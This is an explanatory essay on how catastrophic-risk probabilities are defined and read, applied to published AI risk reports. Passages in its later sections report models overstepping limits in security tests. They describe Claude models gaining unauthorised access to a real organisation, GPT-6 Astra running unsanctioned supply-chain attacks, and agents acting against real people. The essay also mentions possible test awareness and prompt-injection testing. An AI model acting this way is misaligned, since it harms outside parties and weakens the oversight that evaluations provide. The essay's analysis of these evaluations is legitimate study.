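# Reference classes, probability spaces and Goodhart's law in estimates of catastrophic risk

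## What a statement of catastrophic risk has to contain

An estimate of catastrophic risk is a claim about how likely a very harmful event is, usually one that has never happened or has happened only a few times. Physicists have made such estimates before switching on new particle colliders, space agencies make them for launches, and AI companies now publish them for their own models. The estimates can be numbers ("one in a million") or words ("very low risk"). Companies and regulators use them to decide whether an activity may go ahead, although the estimators have often left unclear what the probability refers to.

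In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its most capable systems. The company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Most press coverage led with the higher rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

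A reader cannot tell from the rating alone whether "low" means one chance in fifty or one in fifty thousand. It is also unclear whether the rating covers a month or the models' whole working life, whether it covers one model or all of them together, and whether it assumes that Anthropic's own monitoring works. "Low" may not even describe a probability. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of a harm's probability and its severity, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that "probability", "severity" and even "combination" are open to interpretation. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refer to both probability and expected harm: under one claim the company argues that a type of misalignment is "very unlikely", and under another that the "expected harm" from a different type is "low". Expected harm is the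 probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so it can be low for a likely but small accident as well as for an unlikely disaster. Anthropic sets out its threat model and definitions in separate sections, which anyone checking the rating has to read first.

### Outcomes, events and units

When a die is rolled, an outcome is one complete result, such as a four. An event is any set of outcomes, so "a six" contains one outcome and "an even number" contains three. A probability space consists of the set of possible outcomes, the events defined on it, and the probability given to each event. Mathematicians write it as (Ω, F, P) and require that no probability is negative, that the whole set Ω has probability 1, and that the probability of any one of a group of mutually exclusive events happening is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, P(six) = 1/6 and P(even) = 1/2.

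These figures hold per roll. The roll is the exposure unit, the thing that a probability is counted per, and over a time span that takes in four rolls the chance of at least one six is about 52%. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that some stated condition holds. If someone glimpses the die and reports truthfully that the number is even, the chance of a six becomes

P(six | even) = P(six and even) / P(even) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

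Nobody has a complete list of what an AI system with access to a company's code and computers might do, the way we have one for the faces of a die, so whoever estimates the risk has to draw one up. Any route to disaster missing from that list gets a probability of zero by default. One claim in Anthropic's August argument, "Threat modeling is sufficient", addresses this problem. A reader who rejects that claim has reason to distrust the overall rating, even if they accept every other step.

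The event must be defined with the same care. In February 2026, Anthropic defined "sabotage risk" for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the risk of autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The definition excluded cases in which intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role, and Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". That rating therefore doesn't cover how likely a person is to succeed in using the model to help build a weapon. A reviewer can also accept a rating for one event while worrying about a related one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.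 These judgements are consistent because a model can cross a warning threshold without causing a catastrophe.

People can easily drop or add conditions when they repeat an estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* (Outlook India, 2026) reported that he also called the risk from existing models "low", which is consistent because the 10% concerns future systems over ten years. But *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) added the words "without proper safeguards" to the figure, a condition absent from Hubinger's sentence. If, purely for illustration, the probability of extinction is 10% without proper safeguards and negligible with them, and proper safeguards are as likely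 as not, then the unconditional probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0%, or 5%. A smaller ambiguity is in Hubinger's "could", which most listeners will have understood to mean that AI *will* kill everyone with a probability above 10%, but which could also mean only that AI will become able to.

### Frequencies, beliefs and models

A stated probability may report an observed frequency. When a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, one possible meaning, as Gasiola and colleagues note, is that it rained at some point on about 40% of past days with similar conditions. Anybody with the records can repeat the count, but the records don't show which past days were similar enough to include. This is the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many groups of cases, and the frequency of the event differs from group to group. An estimator will get a different figure for the same AI system depending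 on whether they count the failures of all software, all AI models or one company's recent models.

A probability may also measure a person's degree of belief. Such a number can be defined precisely through betting. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. This definition is awkward for human extinction, since nobody could collect. Other people can check a person's degrees of belief only across many predictions, by seeing whether about one in ten of the events the person puts at 10% happen. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. As Financial Express stressed in *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), it was his personal view and did not mean that Anthropic had officially assigned a 10% probability to extinction.

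The number may also be the output of a model, in the statistician's sense of a calculation from assumptions. If a valve fails once in a hundred uses and its backup also fails once in a hundred, an engineer may multiply the two and report one in ten thousand. That result holds only if the failures are independent. If a single frost could disable both valves, it would be far too low. Anthropic's August argument has steps that resemble such a calculation, but with words instead of numbers. It describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases could reasonably mean 1% and 60%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of unmitigated harm, or 0.1% and 80%, which leaves 0.02%, a twentieth as much.

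Real assessments mix the three. METR (2026) agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating for Claude Opus 4.6, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is a judgement about Anthropic's argument, supported by a count of incidents over a short period.

Mixing degrees of belief with measurements can mislead people when the numbers aren't labelled. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold is a software engineer writing on a personal blog, and he offers no survey of what listeners believe, but the worry is reasonable. It is a reason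 not to present a degree of belief as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the belief is uninformative or that "a serious risk" would have informed anyone better.

### Chance and ignorance

Even a well-labelled probability can combine two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world, so even someone who knows everything about a fair die cannot predict the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. An issue brief on AI risk from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) illustrates the difference with a die. The observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Looking at the other three sides would remove this epistemic uncertainty, but the aleatoric uncertainty about the next roll would remain.

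The brief treats uncertainty about AI risk mostly as ignorance. That seems right for the question behind Anthropic's rating, since whether a given model has a hidden disposition to sabotage is a fact about the model, however poorly anyone knows it. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" for its unreleased "Model 2" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability. Confidence can fall in this way without any change in the model's behaviour. An estimate may also be right even when the case for it is poor. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, but the risk may still have been very low.

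The distinction matters once an activity is repeated. If each deployment of a system carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over a hundred deployments is about 63%. If instead there is a 1% chance that the system has a flaw that causes a disaster every time, and a 99% chance that it has no flaw, the chance of disaster over a hundred deployments is still 1%, and the first deployment reveals which is true. Someone who hears only "1%" cannot tell which case the estimator means.

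### Which catastrophe

"All humans die" at least describes a clear event. A warning quoted by Mother Jones in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) combines two different events. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw "a reasonable chance" of a world where, in six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people "or where the government is overthrown". A coup might kill few people, and a terrible epidemic might leave every government in place. The probability that at least one of the two happens is at least as high as the probability of the likelier one, but the listener does not learn which is likelier.

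Extinction, permanent disempowerment (humans survive but lose control of their future for good) and the death of at least a million people are separate events. With today's population, extinction would involve at least a million deaths, so it cannot be more probable than an event that kills at least a million people. Disempowerment might involve no deaths. A person could consistently assign 2% to extinction, 10% to disempowerment and 15% to at least a million deaths, and give any of the three as their "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

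"Existential catastrophe", the term that much of the academic literature prefers, does not remove the difficulty. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the plausible definitions, beginning with the simplest, the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so she argues that only premature extinction can count. She adds that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other beings with comparable intelligence and sentience replaced humans. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under that definition, a sentient AI system that killed every human and flourished afterwards might not have caused an existential catastrophe, though a newspaper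 reader would probably take the phrase to include such an event.

The repaired version is also too narrow. It leaves out a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and a worldwide dictatorship that lasts for good. To include such cases, Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This is an *ex post* definition, since it depends on how things turn out. People living under a seemingly permanent dictatorship could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had occurred, because the regime might still fall. Helping someone across a road would also count as an existential catastrophe if it unforeseeably led to such a dictatorship a century later. Greaves thinks this second result may be merely odd, but it gives her a reason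 to consider *ex ante* definitions, which are based on the loss of expected value.

The choice of probabilities matters here too. Greaves favours "imaging" on the event, which means asking how things would go if the event were to happen. Ordinary conditioning means asking what else is likely given the news that it has happened, and that news can be bad because of what it reveals as well as what the event causes. Other definitions refer to the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves suggests that the best version of these is equivalent to the expected-value definition, though she admits that her argument is not watertight.

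Value-based definitions make estimates harder to compare. Greaves notes that people disagree about whether premature extinction would be very bad, partly because they disagree about whether it is a loss if happy future people never exist. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything that AI systems will do and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe. Defining catastrophe by the number of deaths by a fixed date avoids this problem, but it leaves out a dictatorship that takes power without killing anyone.

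This freedom to choose a definition becomes a problem when something depends on the result. Goodhart's law is the observation that once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted to measure. For example, an AI provider whose legal duties grow with its assessed risk has an incentive to pick the method that puts it in a lower risk class. Gasiola and colleagues call this practice "risk hacking".

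### Very small probabilities

Most of these difficulties also affect rain forecasts. A small probability of a huge harm differs first in that there are no past events to count. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain can be too low by a factor of at most 2.5, since no probability exceeds 1, and a few months of weather will expose a habitual error. But an estimate of one in a million for the annual risk of some disaster can be too low by a factor of a thousand without anybody noticing. If the true annual risk is one in a thousand, the chance of ten years without the disaster is still about 99%, compared with 99.999% if it is one in a million, so ten quiet years hardly help to tell the two apart.

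That gap matters in practice because the stakes are so high. With a world population of about eight billion, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to eight million. A regulator might approve an activity with large benefits on the first figure and forbid it on the second. The size of the estimate matters for prevention too. Greaves notes that, because the possible catastrophes are so large, reducing their probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value. But that value is proportional to the reduction, so if the estimated reduction is a thousand times too large, the estimated benefit is too.

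## How the choice of event and unit changes the number

Two people can give figures for the risk of the same system that differ by a factor of a thousand or more and both be right, because one counts risk per use and the other per year. The choice of event also matters. Gasiola and colleagues list three things that "a 40% chance of rain" could mean: that it rained on 40% of similar past days, that the chance of rain is 40% at any given moment of the day, or that rain will certainly fall but only on about 40% of the area. The event is rain at some point in the day in the first case, rain at a particular moment in the second, and rain at a particular place in the third.

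They argue that if the chance of rain at any moment is 40%, it will rain for about 40% of the day, so rain at some point is close to certain. That conclusion needs a further assumption. If showers come and go independently, a dry day is very unlikely. But if a large front has a 40% chance of arriving overnight and bringing rain all day, and the day otherwise stays dry, the chance of rain is 40% both for each minute and for the whole day. To get the probability per day from the probability per minute, a forecaster must also know how far rain in one minute depends on rain in another. AI systems raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

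### How people read a rain forecast

Weather forecasters seldom explain which event a "30% chance of rain" refers to. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. Respondents picked the most and the least appropriate of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the share of days. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading as the most appropriate, but only between a fifth and a third of respondents in each European city did. The Europeans most often chose 30% of the time as the most appropriate reading and the share of days as the least appropriate. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several respondents in New York and Berlin said that three in ten meteorologists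 expected rain.

Even the New York result may overstate how many people know the correct meaning. The psychologist Susan Joslyn, whose team questioned 450 college students, told the journalist Begley that only about half the population knows it.

Long exposure to rain probabilities helped people understand them only a little. Media in Amsterdam had used them since 1975, yet most people there misread them. Across all five cities, the correlation between the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts and choosing the correct reading was 0.2. But the misreadings hardly affected what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the correct reading would take an umbrella on an hour-long errand once the chance of rain reached 56%, while those who took the percentage as the share of the region where it would rain would take one at 51%.

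People can misunderstand a probability when they assume the wrong unit. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem if they took Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, but many patients thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist discovered the misunderstanding only after changing the wording.

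The probability also depends on the size of the area. In a 1980 study that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, Allan Murphy's team asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, what a forecast of a 30% chance of rain meant. The official meaning, a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the forecast area, was chosen by 39%, while 56% thought it meant a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Rain somewhere in the area is at least as likely as rain at a given house, and usually more likely. Similarly, the probability that *some* AI model causes a disaster is at least as high as the probability that a specific model does.

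### From one interaction to a year

Gasiola and colleagues apply the point to AI by comparing two events. The chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year is much higher because it builds up across users and over time. Reporting only the smaller number to get a lower risk class would be a form of risk hacking.

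Let p be the probability that one interaction causes harm, and n the number of interactions in a year. Each interaction passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, meaning that harm in one makes harm in another neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply. All n interactions then pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

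For four rolls of a die, with p = 1/6, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a 52% chance of at least one six. When n × p is far below 1, the result is close to n × p, so a thousand interactions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk together carry a risk of about 0.1%.

Suppose a system has 10¹² (a trillion) interactions a year, each with a 10⁻¹² probability of causing harm. On average, it causes 10¹² × 10⁻¹² = 1 harm a year. The probability of a year without any harm is (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²), or about 37%, so the probability of at least one harm in a year is about 63%.

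Suppose instead that the harm can come only from a hidden flaw, like the one in the earlier example of a hundred deployments. The flaw is present with probability 10⁻⁴, and a system that has it causes harm with probability 10⁻⁸ per interaction. Before anyone knows whether the flaw exists, the risk per interaction is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹², exactly as before. The yearly probability is

10⁻⁴ × [1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ], with n = 10¹².

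The expression in square brackets is practically 1, since a flawed system would cause about 10,000 harms in a year. The probability of at least one harm is therefore about 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, more than 6,000 times lower than 63%. The simple formula fails here because the interactions are not independent. If one interaction caused harm, we would know that the flaw exists, and the probability of harm in the next interaction would rise from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸.

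| Interactions | At least one harm, if independent | At least one harm, if from a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.006% |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 trillion | 63% | 0.01% |

The two cases are almost identical for the first million interactions, so a small trial gives an estimator no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who knows only that each of the year's trillion interactions has a 10⁻¹² chance of harm can conclude very little about the probability of harm during the year. That probability is 10⁻¹² if harm occurs in either every interaction or none, and 100% if exactly one interaction a year causes harm and nobody can predict which.

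How much this matters depends on the harm. For harms that add up, such as bad medical advice, both versions of the system are expected to cause one a year on average, although a hidden flaw would cause all of its harms together. Extinction can happen only once, so ten thousand interactions that would each be enough to cause it are no worse than one. The expected loss is therefore more than six thousand times smaller in the hidden-flaw case than in the other.

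A hidden flaw of this sort would also become apparent quickly if people survived the harm and noticed it. At a trillion interactions a year, a flawed system would cause its first harm in less than an hour on average, so a harmless first day would almost rule out the flaw. It would give no such reassurance if the trigger were something that arises only later, such as a particular date or a software update.

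Shared causes of this kind do occur. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about one run in 47,000. But the models could get out only because of a misconfiguration in a test environment supplied by Irregular, a private firm, and OpenAI then disclosed the same type of breakout from Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models. The rate of one in 47,000 is an average over runs with and without the misconfiguration, so it is probably far too low for runs with it and too high for the rest.

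### From a year to a century

The same formula converts the risk over one time span into the risk over another, with years in place of interactions. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century. Adding the annual risks gives 10%, which is close, but at 1% a year addition gives 100% instead of 63%. The 0.1% for the fiftieth year is a conditional probability, given no catastrophe in the first 49.

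Converting in the other direction can attribute estimates to people who never made them. If Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% or more within a decade is taken as exactly 10% and spread evenly, it corresponds to about 1.05% a year, or 65% over a century. Hubinger gave neither of those numbers, and he presumably does not think the danger is the same every year, since he called the risk from existing models low.

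A constant yearly risk is a fair assumption for asteroid impacts, whose causes barely change within a century, but a bad one for a technology whose capabilities, safeguards and number of users change quickly. If a risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles annually, the probability of a catastrophe within ten years is about 72%, compared with 1% if the risk stays constant. If the risk halves annually instead, the probability over the whole century is only about 0.2%. The assumption also fails when most of the danger lies in a short transition, such as the years between building a very capable system and learning to control it.

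Uncertainty about the annual rate can cause errors in converting an annual risk into a risk over a century. Suppose an estimator thinks there is a 1% chance that the world faces a 10% risk of catastrophe every year, and a 99% chance that it faces none. The risk for the first year is 0.1%. The risk over a century is about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that no year carries any risk. Treating the years as independent and compounding the 0.1% would give 9.5%. Each year without a catastrophe also makes the 10% rate less likely, so the estimator should lower the figure for the next year.

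### Successful attempts and harm per year

Security tests usually measure success per attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, includes a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants malicious instructions in material that the model reads. The rate at which the model resisted these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts would therefore fall from about 98% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but the attacker's chance rises to about 88% over a thousand attempts.

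Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An average failure rate of 0.21% could mean that every attack has a small chance of working, or that about one attack in 500 works every time and an attacker who finds it can reuse it. OpenAI uses a stricter unit in some of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It gives the attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in all of them.

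A successful attempt in a test doesn't establish that a model would cause harm in the world. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But the models' safeguards were off, no security team was there to respond, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

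To get from there to harm per year, one needs to know how many attackers try, how many get into a network, and how many finish before the defenders react. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in ten gets in and that one in twenty of those reaches its target undetected. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success. Twenty attempts a year give a 9.5% chance of at least one successful attack, and a thousand give over 99%. The number of attempts may also depend on the model. Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, but the median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor. Lower costs could lead to more attempts, and so a higher risk per year, even with the same success rate.

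The 100% is also specific to that network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a different set of security tasks, the model solved none of the challenges at the hardest level.

### Total and marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose the probability of some catastrophe this year is 1% without a new system and 1.5% with it. The result can correctly be reported as a total risk of 1.5%, an increase of half a percentage point, or an increase of 50%. A company and its critics will probably quote different figures. "A 50% increase" is the least informative on its own, since it would also describe a rise from 1 in a billion to 1.5 in a billion.

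Marginal risk also depends on what else one assumes to exist. Suppose two companies each release a model that could help terrorists build a weapon, and either model alone would be enough. Withdrawing only one would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk given the other's. Yet together the models may have raised the total risk from 1% to 1.5%. A similar problem arises when a company compares each model with its predecessor. Ten successive comparisons could each show a rise of only half a percentage point while the total rises from 1% to 6%.

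### What a rate per test run says about deployment

In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. The model was supposed to carry out a security exercise against permitted targets, and AISI counted the runs in which it went beyond them and completed such an attack. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but its set of tests was smaller.

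The exposure unit here is a simulated run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block this kind of activity) switched off. The 29.2% is therefore a conditional probability, not the share of customer conversations in which Astra attacks someone. Most customers never ask for anything like a security exercise, and the public version of the model has its safeguards on. Without those filters, Astra exceeded its instructions fairly often in this setting, and 4.6 times as often as Sol, a difference of 23 percentage points.

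Making the instructions slightly clearer greatly reduced how often Astra completed an attack. Under AISI's earlier instructions, it did so in 26 of 50 runs (52%), according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When the evaluators stated that anything not on their list was out of bounds, it did so in 4 of 49 (8%). Nobody knows how clearly the average customer writes instructions.

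AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs that its surroundings were not real. It is unclear which way this could have skewed the results, since a model might act with less restraint when no real person can be hurt, or with more when it appears to be under test. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

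Other models have done something similar on the live internet. AISI disclosed in August that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. One can report this as 8% of runs, as 19 separate actions or as a single incident. The 8% also isn't the rate for any one model, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

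OpenAI's own tests put the models in the opposite order. One evaluation tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In a separate simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

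These results don't contradict AISI's, because the events and tasks are different. Which model is more likely to overstep its instructions therefore depends on the event and the task. Because outsiders designed AISI's test, it is probably the better guide to situations that OpenAI did not have in mind when it trained Astra. OpenAI notes in its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

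Converting any of these rates into a yearly figure for the public version requires more numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one session in 100,000 resembles AISI's test and all other sessions are harmless. Suppose also that Astra would complete an attack in 29.2% of the sessions resembling the test if nothing stopped it, and that safeguards block 99% of those attacks. The risk of a completed attack is then about 3 in 100 million per session. A billion sessions a year would produce about 29 completed attacks on average, or about 0.3 if the safeguards block 99.99%.

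## The reference class problem and its Bayesian form

The yearly figure for GPT-6 Astra depended on an invented assumption that one session in 100,000 resembles AISI's test. Finding the real share requires deciding what "resembles" means. It might mean that the user asks for a security exercise, that the instructions are ambiguous, or that the model can reach software other people rely on. Each criterion selects a different group of sessions, and Astra may attack at a different rate in each. So an estimator who has defined the event, the exposure unit and the time span still has to choose which cases to count.

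### One man in many classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the reference class problem in 1949 for the probability of a single future event. The usual example is John Smith, who is fifty, and we want the probability that he will live to 61. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) traces the example to the logician John Venn. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) describes Smith as a "consumptive Englishman", meaning an Englishman with tuberculosis. Suppose 80% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live to 61, but only 40% of fifty-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Smith belongs to both groups and to many others, such as left-handed men and people who own a dog.

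Philosophers distinguish the metaphysical question of whether Smith has one true probability of reaching 61, whatever anyone knows about him, from the epistemic question of which class we should use when we have to give a number.

Many philosophers regard the problem as fatal to frequentism, the view that probabilities are relative frequencies, but harmless to other views of probability. Hájek argues that the rival views, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. He answers the metaphysical question by treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and another given that he has tuberculosis, and he need not have an unconditional probability as well. According to Hubert, Hájek thinks that the epistemic problem will remain whatever we say about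 the metaphysical one.

Some frequentists deny that single cases have probabilities. Richard von Mises held that "the probability of winning a battle" has no place in his theory, just as the physicist's concept of work doesn't apply to an actor reciting his part. He would presumably have said the same about human extinction. Hubert proposes that physics settles the metaphysical question, because the laws of nature determine what would happen if we repeated a process such as a coin toss indefinitely. He concedes that we can rarely extract such predictions from the laws for complex systems, so his proposal offers little help in estimating the risk from an AI system.

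### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The usual advice, which also goes back to Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If someone has followed enough fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, we should use their survival rate for Smith. Doctors work in a similar way. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from data on women with a certain genetic mutation, and it was surely more useful to her than the rate among all women.

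But the advice doesn't specify how narrow a class can become before its statistics stop being reliable. The narrowest class contains only Smith. Its survival rate is either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until he dies or turns 61. Each condition we add makes the remaining cases more like his but leaves fewer of them. The trade-off is severe for AI. The class of all software contains a vast number of failures, most of which provide little evidence about a system that can plan, while the class of systems more capable than any human has no members yet.

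The advice also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. If we have statistics for Englishmen and for people with tuberculosis, but none for Englishmen with tuberculosis, Reichenbach advises drawing no conclusion and collecting more data. Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that we can often do better. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Car ownership is 60% among all residents of south-facing flats and 40% among all residents of the third floor.

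Thorn forms every pair of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of them. Both own a car in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of all pairs, and neither does in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so the probability that Robert owns a car is 50%. In general, if the two frequencies are r₁ and r₂, the formula is

r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)].

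This seems sensible for Robert, but it gives strange results for rare events. The formula treats 50% as neutral, so combining two frequencies below 50% gives a figure lower than either. If two classes each show a 1% rate of disaster, the combined figure is about 1 in 9,800. Adding a third such class would make it about one in a million. Yet if 1% is also the rate among cases in general, membership in these classes gives no reason to change the estimate, which should stay at 1%. Someone who wanted a low estimate could therefore get one by thinking of more such classes.

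### Reference classes for extinction by AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. These classes are sets of past events that such an arrival might plausibly belong to. For each, he measured how often extinction or a serious malfunction followed, or what share of resources the newcomer took. The table gives his fifty-year figures for the classes that bear on extinction.

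| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest and highest | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newly dominant species, such as humans | Share of other species it drives extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
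| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

Freitas-Groff interprets and combines these classes in different ways to get priors (starting probabilities, before any more specific argument) for extinction caused by AGI by 2070. They range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700. Most of his classes cover what happens after a new species or invention appears, so the priors are best read as conditional on someone building AGI.

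Much of the spread comes from the choice of class. The average for newly dominant species is more than a thousand times the average for asteroids and similar threats. Freitas-Groff lists reasons for and against using each class. Most arguments about superhuman AI concern intelligence in general, so they should apply to intelligent species too, but AI might cause extinction in quite different ways than an animal would. Asteroids are a natural benchmark for something that people claim could kill everyone, but asteroids don't have goals.

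The result also depends on the type of average. An arithmetic mean adds the n figures and divides by n, so one large value can dominate it. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root, so values near zero pull it down. For newly dominant species, the arithmetic mean is about thirteen times the geometric mean.

Even a single class can give very different results, depending on how one counts its members. No invention has yet caused human extinction, and an observed frequency of zero would imply that none ever could. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a prior over possible extinction rates, known as Beta(0.5, 0.5). After n threatening inventions without an extinction, it gives an estimated rate of

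0.5 / (n + 1).

His figures correspond to about 81 separate inventions or about seven categories of invention. The same history gives a rate of 0.61% with n = 81 and about 6% with n = 7. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would change the formula to 1 / (n + 2) and roughly double both results.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and says he weighted some classes by intuition. Parts of his summary are also inconsistent. For AI systems to date, for example, the geometric mean is higher than the highest value, which is impossible if he calculated both from the same figures.

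He has a good answer to the complaint that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", with each side insisting on its favourite class. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is well above 10%, for instance, has to rely on what humans did to other species or on an argument that goes beyond past frequencies. He also found that the classes support an estimate of between 5% and 60% for the share of human resources under AGI control, much higher than the probability of extinction they support.

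### Whether any class is close enough

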